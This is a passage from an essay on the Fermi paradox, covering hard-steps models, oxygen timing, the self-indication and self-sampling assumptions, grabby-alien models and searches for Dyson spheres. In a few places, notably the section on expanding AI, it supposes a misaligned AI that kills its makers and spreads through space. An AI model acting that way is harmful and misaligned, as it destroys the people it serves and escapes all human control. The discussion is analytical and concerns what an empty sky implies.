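Carter assumed that some steps were hard and tried to work out how many there had been. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg, Drexler and colleagues instead chose the steps and used their dates to estimate how hard they were. Sandberg and Drexler also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so this isn't a wholly independent check on it.

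The study covers four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It assumes that the usual waiting time for each could be anywhere from minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with every power of ten equally likely, and calculates how well each combination of waiting times fits the dates of these transitions on Earth. It compares Earth only with planets that complete all four transitions in time, because only those planets would have anyone to study their history.

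The dates count heavily against short waiting times. If complex cells usually evolved within a million years, they would hardly have taken two billion here. But the dates don't count against long ones. As the waiting times grow, the fit levels off at

n! ÷ Tⁿ

instead of falling to zero. Planets that succeed against odds of a million to one have the same kind of history as planets that succeed against odds of a trillion to one.

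| Chance that an Earth-like planet completes all four transitions | Probability before considering the dates | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

Given the dates, there is an 89% probability that the chance of intelligent life arising is below one in 10²⁴, in which case we would probably be alone in the observable universe. The past steps would then account for the whole Great Filter, and we could infer nothing from the silence about the dangers ahead.

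As with the 2018 paper, though, much depends on the range chosen at the start. The dates can show that the transitions were probably slow, but the weight given to waiting times of a trillion years or more depends only on the starting range. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that reversing their conclusion, to get even odds that the chance is above 1%, would require ruling out in advance any waiting time longer than about 10 billion years, roughly twice Earth's habitable period. That would be hard to justify for transitions nobody fully understands. They also acknowledge that the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence, would undermine their result.

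New discoveries could help settle how hard some of these steps were. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so that step can't have been very hard, and finding a second independent origin of life would show that the first step wasn't very hard either. The model predicts that any life on Mars shares an ancestor with life on Earth, in which case finding it would not be the bad news that Bostrom feared.

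Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also predict that climate models will show planets around red dwarfs to be hostile to complex life. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, the extra time would let them produce at least 10,000 times as many civilisations as planets with Earth's lifespan, and it would be odd to find ourselves orbiting the Sun.

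### Waiting for oxygen

Geologists can easily think of things that could have delayed our arrival, although Carter said this was hard. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that each transition may have happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and that there may have been no hard steps.

Their main example is oxygen. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained almost none. Complex cells need at least a little oxygen, and animals need more. Humans need more than half of today's level, judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years. People could therefore have lived here for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Photosynthesis supplied the oxygen, and in some models, once photosynthesis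 had evolved, oxygen was bound to reach modern levels eventually.

Biologists often take a transition to be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations, including that the transition may also have happened earlier, in lineages that died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, one group of amoebae acquired its own photosynthetic bodies about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants, and only three species are known. If these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them.

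The first appearance of life or intelligence may also prevent a second. New life forming today would have to compete with bacteria that have adapted over billions of years, and oxygen in the air would destroy the chemistry it needed. Humans may have similarly outcompeted Neanderthals. On this view, intelligence could look unique because the first species to have it took over the niche.

These are good reasons not to treat uniqueness as proof of difficulty, but they don't show that the transitions were easy, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Rising oxygen also explains the timing of some transitions better than others. Wilman and colleagues date oxygen's first build-up to about 2.4 billion years ago and the oldest fossils of complex cells to about 1.78 billion, some 600 million years later. Such cells may have existed long before they left fossils,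 or the step may have been hard even with oxygen available.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of the oxygen explanation, in which the last two transitions could not happen until conditions were right. This made short waiting times more plausible, but chances below one in 10¹² still received more than 60% of the probability. The result doesn't refute Mills and colleagues either, because long waiting times remain plausible only if the starting range includes them.

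Hanson's main argument for the Great Filter starts from the fact that we see no alien civilisations, and requires only that something on the path to a spreading civilisation be very improbable. It doesn't depend on the hard-steps model, although Mills and colleagues write that the Great Filter does. If Mills and colleagues are right that the biological steps were easy, the improbability has to lie elsewhere, possibly in geology, because a planet with a different mass or composition might gain oxygen too late or not at all. That would still be an early filter. If the right geological conditions were also likely, the filter must be late.

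Doubt about hard steps should therefore raise concern about a late filter, though perhaps not by much. In the earlier example, a late filter had a 1% chance before accounting for the silence. Halving the chance of an early filter from 38% to 19% raises the chance of a late one, given the silence, from 2.6% to 5%.

Telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets may eventually test the disagreement. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding oxygen produced by life on many of them would suggest that neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis was a hard step. By Hanson's reasoning, that would make it more likely that the Great Filter is still ahead of us.

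## Does our own existence suggest that the filter lies ahead?

By one line of reasoning, our existence is strong evidence that civilisations like ours are common, which would undermine Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion that intelligent life is very rare. If such civilisations are common and none has visibly spread through space, something probably stops them at a stage we have not yet reached.

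Suppose a couple toss a coin to decide how many guests to invite to their wedding, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. They number the invitations, and one reaches you. They could easily have left you out, so before you look at the number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats your existence like this invitation, as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist.

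Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you instead reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers of your kind, here the people on the guest list. Someone would open an invitation however the coin landed, so opening one is no evidence about the coin, and the odds stay even.

Now you see that your invitation is number 7. A random guest has a one-in-ten chance of holding that number at the small wedding and a one-in-a-thousand chance at the large one. Under either rule, seeing the number multiplies the odds of heads by 100.

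| What you know | Odds under SSA | Odds under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You have an invitation | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 for tails |
| It is number 7 | 100 to 1 for heads | 1 to 1 |

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, get the same odds for a case in which God tosses a coin and creates either ten people or a thousand in numbered rooms. At a real wedding the SIA answer is clearly right, because you existed beforehand and might not have been invited. It is much less clear that existence works the same way, because nobody exists before being created.

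### A million planets

Katja Grace applied SIA to the Great Filter in *SIA doomsday* (2010). Suppose a region of space has a million planets suitable for life, and the filter lets only about one in a million through. If the filter comes before our stage, about one planet produces a civilisation like ours. If it comes after our stage, all million planets do, and about one of those civilisations goes on to spread. The sky could look equally empty in both cases, but the second case has a million times as many civilisations like ours. SIA therefore turns even odds into a million to one in favour of a late filter.

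Ordinary evidence for an early filter can hardly outweigh this. Someone who was 99.9% sure of an early filter before applying SIA would afterwards think a late one about 1,000 times as likely as an early one. Shulman and Bostrom give a more extreme example, in which intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if the other evidence favoured the second hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that this hypothesis was false. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such confidence may seem objectionable when it comes from so little observation.

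But SIA favours more civilisations only up to a point, because if intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, we would expect to see other civilisations and to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA favours intelligence evolving fairly reliably but usually taking several billion years.

Grace's own illustration in *SIA doomsday* has only three planets and three stages of development, with humanity at the middle stage.

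| Position of the filter | Planets reaching the first stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the three positions start out equally likely, SIA weights them 1 to 1 to 3, because those are the numbers of planets at our stage. This raises the probability that the filter is ahead from 33% to 60%.

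Hanson had favoured SIA, partly because it blocks an older argument that humanity will end soon. In *Very Bad News*, he accepted Grace's reasoning, drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became far more eager to improve refuges.

Our existence favours a late filter even if we take into account that we live on Earth in particular, with its own continents and history. Suppose there are four planets. If an early filter leaves life on only one of them, the chance that Earth is the one is 1 in 4. If the filter is late, all four have life, so Earth certainly does. Life on Earth therefore favours a late filter by four to one, just as counting civilisations does. Brian Tomasik objected in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* that the number of other planets with civilisations is irrelevant because we know we live on Earth, but he later withdrew the objection.

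### What SIA implies about AI

Grace also used SIA to argue against the kind of AI catastrophe in which AI from Earth fills the reachable universe. If that is going to happen, almost no filter can remain ahead of us, so civilisations like ours must be very rare. SIA counts heavily against any hypothesis that makes such civilisations very rare.

Suppose three hypotheses about civilisations at our stage are equally likely: they usually produce an expanding AI, they usually keep control of their AI and expand with its help, or they almost always fall silent. Suppose also that the million-planet region can contain only one civilisation like ours under either of the first two hypotheses, but a million under the third. Under SIA, the probability of each of the first two falls from a third to about one in a million, and the third becomes practically certain.

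A reader of Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* concluded that we should worry less about AI, relative to other risks, than we otherwise would. This conclusion applies only to AI that expands. SIA makes silent AI more likely, along with everything else that could stop civilisations from spreading, from nuclear war to a harmless barrier to space travel.

### Civilisations need time to appear

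Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then noticed that it leaves out time. An empty sky would be no sign of a filter if we had appeared two thousand years after our galaxy formed, because we would have no reason to expect neighbours, but it would be overwhelming evidence of one if we had appeared after a trillion years. Armstrong concluded that we should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as we do and see nobody else.

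There could be many civilisations like ours without any filter ahead. Life might take so long to get going that civilisations all over the galaxy are reaching our stage now, before any has had time to spread. SIA favours this hypothesis too, because it implies that there are many of them.

Armstrong also showed that the result depends on which possible worlds you start with. He imagined two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations as the other, and SIA doubles the weight of the world with more. If all four worlds start out equally likely, the probability of a late filter stays at 50%. With another set of starting probabilities, it falls from 90% to 88%.

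Grace replied that SIA does favour a late filter when the possible worlds are the same size, and that one can always cancel this effect by assuming the early-filter worlds are bigger. This reply seems right, since the filter's position gives us no reason to expect more planets. The hypothesis that civilisations are all appearing now is also strained. Probes could cross the galaxy in a few million years, so after more than 13 billion years without any civilisation, a great many would have to reach our stage within a few million years of one another. Armstrong himself expected SIA to raise the chance of doom slightly once someone worked through a realistic range of cases.

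*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) simulates when civilisations appear and how those that expand prevent later ones from arising. In the simulated world that best fits what we observe, about 2.5% of civilisations at our stage go on to expand. Cook calls this an example of Grace's argument. The figure is from a single simulated world, not an average, but it suggests that a model with realistic timing can be much less pessimistic than the million-planet example.

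### An infinite universe

If the universe is infinite, it contains infinitely many civilisations like ours whether the filter is early or late. SIA then seems unable to favour either. Believers in SIA can't easily set this possibility aside. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1.

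In *Anthropics in infinite universes*, Armstrong answers that the same objection would prevent us from learning anything. An infinite universe without gravity would still contain places where things seemed to fall by chance, so by that reasoning our own observations of gravity would be no evidence for it, which nobody accepts. He proposes calculating the proportion of observers inside a huge sphere who make a given observation, then finding what that proportion approaches as the sphere grows.

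The same method can rescue Grace's argument. If we compare two spheres of equal size, one from a universe with an early filter and one from a universe with a late filter, the second contains a million times as many civilisations like ours in the million-planet example. That ratio stays the same however large the spheres become. This seems a reasonable way to compare infinite universes, but it is an extra assumption. Armstrong accepts that other ways of taking the limit correspond to different questions and may give different probabilities.

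### Simulated observers

SIA counts everyone in our situation, which could include people in computer simulations. *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) points out that a civilisation spread over many galaxies might run simulations of early civilisations like ours. If simulated people can be conscious, these simulations could contain far more observers like us than all real planets do.

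Suppose simulations run by civilisations that had made it through the filter would contain a trillion times as many observers like us as a universe full of real civilisations that never spread. Even if you gave such simulations only a one in a million chance of being possible, the self-indication assumption (SIA) would favour them by about a million to one. We would then almost certainly be living in one, and SIA would no longer give us strong reason to expect a late filter in the world outside.

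Readers of Cook's post discussed two replies. One is that people in a simulation are doomed anyway, because whoever runs it would probably switch it off long before its inhabitants spread to the simulated stars. The other is that Grace's argument still applies if we assume we are not in a simulation. The second reply is more relevant to someone trying to prevent human extinction, who presumably wants to know what to do if Earth is real.

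Still, it is hard to accept SIA when it gives odds of a million to one for a late filter but ignore it when it gives much higher odds that we are in a simulation. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, and anyone who finds the simulation conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt SIA.

### What SSA gives instead

*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), the undergraduate thesis Grace wrote after the original post, compares SIA with SSA and a third rule, which judges possible worlds by the chance that someone in them has exactly your experiences. This third rule usually gives similar answers to SIA. Grace concluded that all three basically imply that more of the filter lies ahead than we would otherwise think, so we should worry more about extinction even before we know which rule is correct.

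Under SSA, this depends on the reference class, the group from which you imagine yourself drawn at random. The three-planet example shows the effect if we count one observer for each stage a planet reaches.

| Rule | Observers in the reference class | Probability that the filter is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | – | 33% |
| SSA | Our stage only | 33% |
| SSA | Our stage and later | 43% |
| SSA | All three stages | 45% |
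| SIA | Any class that includes us | 60% |

If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, SSA doesn't change the odds of where the filter is, because everyone in the class is at our stage wherever the filter is. This is why Bostrom didn't see our existence as evidence about its location. If the class also includes later people, SSA leads to the older doomsday argument, which SIA blocks. If humanity had a vast future, it would be surprising to find yourself among its earliest members, just as it would be surprising to hold invitation number 7 at a wedding with a thousand guests.

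The size of the change depends on how many later people there would be. In the million-planet example, suppose that the one civilisation that spreads grows to a trillion times as many people as a civilisation at our stage. People at our stage make up about one in a trillion of the reference class if the filter is early and one in a million if it is late. SSA then favours a late filter by a million to one, as SIA does. If the later civilisation is no bigger than ours, SSA favours a late filter by only two to one.

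The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives opposite answers about whether an expanding AI lies ahead, depending on whether AIs belong to the reference class. If they do, a universe full of AIs would make it surprising that you are human, so you should doubt that an expanding AI is coming. If only humans count, an AI that wiped out humanity soon would make your early place in human history less surprising, so you should expect such an AI.

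Grace's claim of agreement is therefore too strong, because one natural choice of reference class gives no change. Cook applied SSA with a reference class of observers in all civilisations at least as advanced as ours but not yet expanding, and became about 85% confident that no other civilisation will expand into the part of the universe we could still affect. This is compatible with a filter that lies mostly behind us.

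*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) suggests that the choice between SIA and SSA may matter less for what we do. It uses anthropic decision theory, in which we judge a choice by what would happen if everyone in our situation made it. If the filter is late, a million civilisations may face our choices, but each can affect only its own planetary system. If it is early, there may be only one civilisation like ours, but it could affect the whole region. For someone who wants to do as much good as possible in total, the difference in numbers roughly cancels the difference in reach, so that person should choose what to work on using ordinary estimates of the risks, without adjusting them for our existence.

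### What an empty sky leaves unchanged

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, built a model to work out what a search for expanding civilisations could tell us about our own prospects. It has three unknowns. γ is the rate at which civilisations at our stage appear in a given volume of space, q is the chance that one of them goes on to expand between galaxies, and v is its speed as a share of the speed of light. Each expansion fills a growing sphere, so

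share of space still empty = e^(−γqv³s)

where s, about 1,268 in their units, reflects how much space and time earlier civilisations have had to reach us. The speed appears as a cube because doubling the speed gives a sphere eight times the volume.

They treated every power of ten for γ as equally likely over an enormous range, and left the starting beliefs about q and v open. SIA weights each combination by the number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space, which is proportional to γ times the share of space still empty. This weight is greatest when γ is 1/(qv³s). If civilisations expand rarely or slowly, many more can arise before they fill the universe. Averaging over γ gives a simple rule:

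P(q) → P(q) ÷ q and P(v) → P(v) ÷ v³

with both results rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If you think the share of civilisations like ours that go on to expand, q, is equally likely to be 50% or 0.5%, then after applying SIA you should be 99% sure it is 0.5%. When q could take a wider range of values, the result depends heavily on how likely you considered each value before applying SIA. If you considered every value between 0.01% and 100% equally likely, SIA lowers the average from 50% to 11%. If you spread the probability evenly on a log scale over the same range, SIA lowers the average from 11% to 0.09%.

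Olson and Ord found that the lower chance of expansion could not come entirely from something harmless, such as civilisations choosing to stay at home. If q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving until the technology exists and then deciding to use it, SIA lowers our estimate of each one. Every danger that all civilisations must face therefore looks worse.

Finding no expanding civilisations would change our estimate of speed but not of survival. Suppose you began with equal confidence that the maximum practical speed is 10% or 90% of the speed of light. A survey that finds nothing has the following effect:

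| Share of visible expanding civilisations the survey would detect | Probability that the slow speed is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| All | 50% |

SIA strongly favors slow travel, but a perfect survey that found no expanding civilizations would cancel that effect. Slow expansions would be visible long before they reached us, so if they were common, such a survey should find some. A survey that could not detect any would leave the effect unchanged.

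The survey can't do the same for q because it gives information about γq, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear, but not about either factor alone. Even finding an expanding civilisation would leave the estimate of q unchanged. If humanity itself began to expand, that would reverse SIA's effect on q, but too late to help us prepare for the dangers along the way.

All of this depends on SIA. In one possible universe nearly every civilisation expands, and in another only one in a million does. If a perfect survey finds nothing, the odds under SIA favour the second universe by a million to one. If our existence is no evidence, as under SSA with a reference class of civilisations at our stage, the silence is the only evidence. Olson and Ord give a range of 110 powers of ten as an example for γ. Given the silence, about 97 of them remain plausible in the first universe and 103 in the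 second, so the odds favour the second by only 1.06 to 1.

Olson and Ord propose a test. If SIA is right and astronomers would so far have missed most expanding civilisations, very fast spacecraft should turn out to be impractical. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to reach a fifth of the speed of light, should run into unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds looked practical, that would discredit both the prediction and the low estimate of humanity's chances of survival. Failure would be only weak evidence for the prediction, because engineers could fail for many ordinary reasons. Olson and Ord also leave open whether astronomers would have missed most expanding civilisations. If astronomers would have noticed nearly all of them, SIA implies nothing unusual about speed, so the test would not apply, but the estimate of our chances would be just as low.

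## What we could see if other civilisations expand quickly

If a civilisation spreads at close to the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light that could have revealed it, so an empty sky may be weak evidence that nobody is on the way. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) modelled a universe containing "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent others from arising there. They proposed the model to explain why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe.

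### Why humanity seems early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but most of its stars are still early in their lifetimes. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable for most of that time, nearly all the opportunities for life to evolve are still to come.

Hard steps are evolutionary transitions that usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. They make it even more surprising that we appeared so early. With n hard steps, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation is proportional to Tⁿ, where T is the time the planet stays habitable. If there are six hard steps, a planet that lasts 50 billion years is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation as one that lasts 5 billion. Hanson and colleagues combined this rule with estimates of when stars form and how long planets last. They found that more than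 99% of civilisations at our level should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

Without hard steps, our early arrival needs little explanation. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), by the physicist S. Jay Olson, puts the average arrival date at 15 to 17 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of about 5 billion, so we are only slightly early. Another possible explanation is that small, long-lived stars are bad hosts for life, for instance because their flares damage the atmospheres of nearby planets. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's, and that planets covered by oceans would avoid most of these problems.

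Their own explanation is that grabby civilisations set a deadline for others to evolve. If grabby civilisations will soon have filled the universe, nobody can evolve in empty space a trillion years from now, so anyone who sees an empty sky must live early, as we do.

### Fitting the model

The first of the model's three parameters is the number of hard steps, n. Because hard steps are evenly spaced on average, the time Earth has left for complex life suggests about four, while the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest twelve or thirteen. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

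The second parameter is a timescale, k, which determines how often grabby civilisations arise. The chance that one has started in a given region by time t is

(t ÷ k)ⁿ

provided no earlier civilisation has taken the region. To estimate k, they assume that today's date is typical of the dates on which grabby civilisations start. This may seem odd, since humanity may never become one. They compare it to standing on an unfamiliar planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 metres. That tells you about the planet's gravity even if you never jump.

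The third parameter is the speed of expansion. They infer from our seeing no grabby civilisations that such civilisations, if there are any, spread at more than half the speed of light.

They then ran simulations that scattered 100 million possible starting points through space and time and deleted every one that an earlier civilisation would already have reached. In these simulations, grabby civilisations arise about once per million galaxies, most of which are much smaller than ours, and by now control 40 to 50% of space. Each eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants became grabby, they would meet another such civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, depending on the parameters.

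| Hard steps and speed | Middle half of starting dates, after the Big Bang | Middle half of waiting times until a first meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps, 50% of light speed | 15.3 to 21.2 billion years | 490 million to 2.2 billion years |
| 12 steps, 75% of light speed | 13.5 to 16.0 billion years | 190 to 880 million years |

If humanity did not expand, the wait would be at least twice as long, because the other civilisations would have to cross the whole distance.

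### How much warning we would get

Suppose a civilisation a billion light years away starts to expand towards us at 90% of the speed of light. For the first billion years we see nothing, because the light from its start is still on the way. The civilisation itself arrives after 1.11 billion years, so the warning lasts about 110 million years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, for a distance d and speed v,

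warning time = d/v − d/c

where c is the speed of light. A hundred million years is a long time for people but less than 1% of the age of the universe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that a search can succeed only during this window. Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, therefore finds it unsurprising that we don't happen to be in it.

The same effect appears if we count civilisations instead of years. In Olson and Ord's model, imagine every expansion whose first light has had time to reach us. If v is the speed as a share of light speed, a fraction v³ of those expansions would have reached us too, and we would never have evolved. We can only ever see the remaining 1 − v³. If grabby civilisations occupy half of space, their formulas give people in the other half an empty sky with probability

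2^(−(1 − v³)/v³)

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning from a billion light years away | Share of expansions that we could see before they arrived | Chance of an empty sky if half of space is occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 billion years | 99.9% | practically zero |
| 50% | 1 billion years | 88% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 330 million years | 58% | 39% |
| 90% | 110 million years | 27% | 77% |
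| 99% | 10 million years | 3% | 98% |

Our empty sky is therefore partly an observation selection effect, because observers like us don't exist in the places with the most to see. The last column also shows how Hanson and colleagues can infer an expansion speed from the absence of visible civilisations. On these assumptions, an empty sky favours 90% of light speed over 50% by about 100 to 1. Expansion at 50%, the speed of the slowest rockets Armstrong and Sandberg considered, would be too slow to explain the empty sky.

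In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson answers two astronomers who distrust this inference. David Kipping objects that no experiment could refute the existence of aliens who are too fast to see. Hanson replies that engineers will find out how fast spacecraft can travel long before we meet anyone. Avi Loeb objects that such speeds need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson replies that he infers the speed from the data rather than assuming it. That inference holds only if grabby civilisations exist, because without them the sky would be empty whatever speed was possible.

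### What this means for expanding AI

The model applies whether or not the expanders are alive. A misaligned AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would count as a grabby civilisation, and it would remove the observers from every region it reached.

This weakens the argument that we would see expanding AI if it were common. In the earlier calculation, 100 civilisations each had a 10% chance of producing an expanding AI, and the probability of seeing none was only 0.003%. But if such AIs spread at 90% of light speed, 73 of the 100 civilisations arose near enough or early enough for their AIs to have reached us already. If any of those 73 had produced one, we would not be here to observe it. We could see expanding AIs only from the other 27, so the probability of seeing none is 0.9²⁷, or about 6%. At 99% of light speed, only three such civilisations are left, and the probability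 rises to 73%.

Leaving out the 73 is right only if our existence is no evidence about how many civilisations like ours there are. This is the case under SSA when the reference class contains only civilisations at our stage. Under SIA, a universe where AI prevents most such civilisations from arising is less probable because it has fewer people in our position. All 100 then count again, and the silence is as strong evidence against a 10% chance as before.

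*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) has since presented a simpler model that doesn't need hard steps, so doubts about them don't affect it. In this model, "infections", such as self-copying probes, start at random in galaxies and make every place they reach unfit for new observers. If they spread at a tenth of light speed and only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one, they would have filled half the universe by now. If they spread at close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

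Kipping's answer also depends on the anthropic rule. Under SSA, we can infer very little from our presence in an untouched region, because survivors always find themselves in one. If observers arise in proportion to infections, SIA most favours a universe that is about 63% full, because an emptier one would produce too few civilisations and a fuller one would leave them too little room.

### Quiet civilisations and humanity's chances

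Some civilisations never become grabby, because something destroys them or they stay small. Hanson and colleagues call the ratio of these quiet civilisations to grabby ones R, so a civilisation at our stage has about a 1/R chance of becoming grabby. They calculated how large R would have to be for us to expect even one quiet civilisation in various places, assuming six hard steps and, where it matters, a lifetime of a million years.

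| Where we expect one quiet civilisation | R must be more than about | Chance that a civilisation like ours becomes grabby |
|---|---|---|
| Active at a time and place we could see today | 1,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| At any time in our galaxy's past | 10,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million | below 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume expansion at the speed of light, and would be four to eight times smaller at half that speed. Even so, we can expect to pick up a radio signal from a neighbour in our galaxy only if almost no civilisation at our stage goes on to spread. A high R means there is a late filter, though the cause could be lost interest as well as extinction.

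Kipping and Loeb both took 1 in 10,000 to be the model's estimate of humanity's chances. Hanson answers that the paper gives no estimate of R. If there has never been another civilisation in our galaxy, R is probably below 10,000 and our chances could be good.

By the same reasoning, finding a quiet civilisation would be bad news even if it were far ahead of us. Hanson argues in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* that alien probes in our skies would mean their makers had got past our stage and still failed to become large and visible. Only finding a huge, visible civilisation would be good news about our own chances of becoming one.

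A low R would mean that something from Earth will probably spread through space. That could be an AI that had replaced us, so a low R would not show that humanity is safe.

### Cook's replication

Cook's 2022 replication treated eight quantities as uncertain, including the number of hard steps and the longest time a planet can stay habitable. It then compared anthropic rules, starting from three sets of beliefs about how common civilisations are. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

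| Rule | Civilisations thought common | Middle case | Civilisations thought rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| SSA, counting civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Under SIA, Cook became almost certain that grabby civilisations will occupy much of the space our descendants could reach. But in the simulated world that best fits our observations, the chance that light from a grabby civilisation reaches us in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

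Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly used SSA, but did not reproduce their conclusion under it. SSA favours hypotheses that make us typical. If planets around long-lived stars are barren, we are typical even without grabby civilisations imposing a deadline. Cook also accused Hanson and colleagues of changing the comparison group. They compared Earth with planets of similar lifespan when they estimated the number of hard steps, but with all planets when they called humanity early. Among planets like Earth we are not particularly early, because star formation will mostly stop and such planets will then die out.

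Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook had chosen the other solution to the puzzle. Cook's starting beliefs put the median for the longest habitable lifetime at about 10 billion years, whereas half of all planets last more than 5,000 billion. If long-lived habitable planets are nearly ruled out from the start, there is little need for a deadline.

Cook conceded that it had been naive to ignore other evidence about the number of hard steps, but had a good answer on the deadline. If expanding civilisations prevent new ones from arising later than 20 billion years after the Big Bang, and some planets have been habitable since year 5 billion, those planets have 15 billion years to produce a civilisation, three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, they are 3⁶, or 729, times as likely as Earth to produce one, so we would still be unusual, though less so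 than without a deadline.

Under SSA, the probability of grabby civilisations depends heavily on whether red dwarfs can have inhabited planets. Cook found that if we were certain they can, grabby civilisations in our future would be more likely than not. Under SIA the answer hardly matters, because SIA favours many civilisations either way.

### What astronomers have searched

Searches for large-scale engineering mostly look for waste heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies. Of the galaxies that appeared larger than a point to the telescope, none turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. About 50 galaxies gave off enough infrared to need a closer look.

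Dust warmed by young stars also glows in the infrared, but galaxies full of young stars emit radio waves in proportion to that glow. Michael Garrett's *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) uses this to rule out false alarms, since machines giving off heat would not produce the matching radio waves. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (Chen and Garrett, 2021) applies a similar test and finds four odd galaxies. It keeps two as potential hosts of a civilisation, mainly because astronomers knew little about them.

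Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters would remove a galaxy full of waste heat, but say that leaving the filters out barely changes their limit on how common such galaxies could be. However, they calculate that limit by assuming that they have detected no civilisation, so the small change can't show whether any of the removed galaxies contains one.

In our galaxy, the best-known candidates came from Project Hephaistos, the search run by Zackrisson and colleagues. In 2024 the project picked seven small red stars from about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. Each gave off the kind of extra infrared expected from a partial Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star. Three more candidates followed.

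Astronomers soon found that background galaxies could explain some of the Dyson sphere candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, and sharper radio images then showed that the one near G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. WISE, the infrared telescope used in the search, has too low a resolution to separate a star from a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven original candidates.

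Ren and colleagues checked the other nine against older images. They found strong signs of a background source for B and C, suggestive signs for A and marginal ones for H and J, but nothing obvious for D, E, F and I. Dorminey (2026), in *NASA’s Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, reports that the galaxies the James Webb Space Telescope found behind two of the candidates appear within an arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) of the stars. *James Webb не обнаружил сфер Дайсона у исследуемых звезд*, a Russian-language news report, identifies the two stars as D and E. If that is right, only F and I still lack any sign of a natural explanation, and the results for the other candidates suggest that one will be found for them too.

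These searches rule out the possibility that many nearby galaxies contain civilisations that use much of the starlight and stay put or spread slowly. We learn much less from them about civilisations that expand quickly. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, puts the typical distance to an intergalactic civilisation at around a billion light years, while half of the galaxies in Huang and colleagues' survey lie within about 275 million. A civilisation that set out from 275 million light years away at 90% of light speed would reach us only 31 million years after the light from its departure. We should therefore expect to find nothing nearby whether or not fast-expanding civilisations exist.

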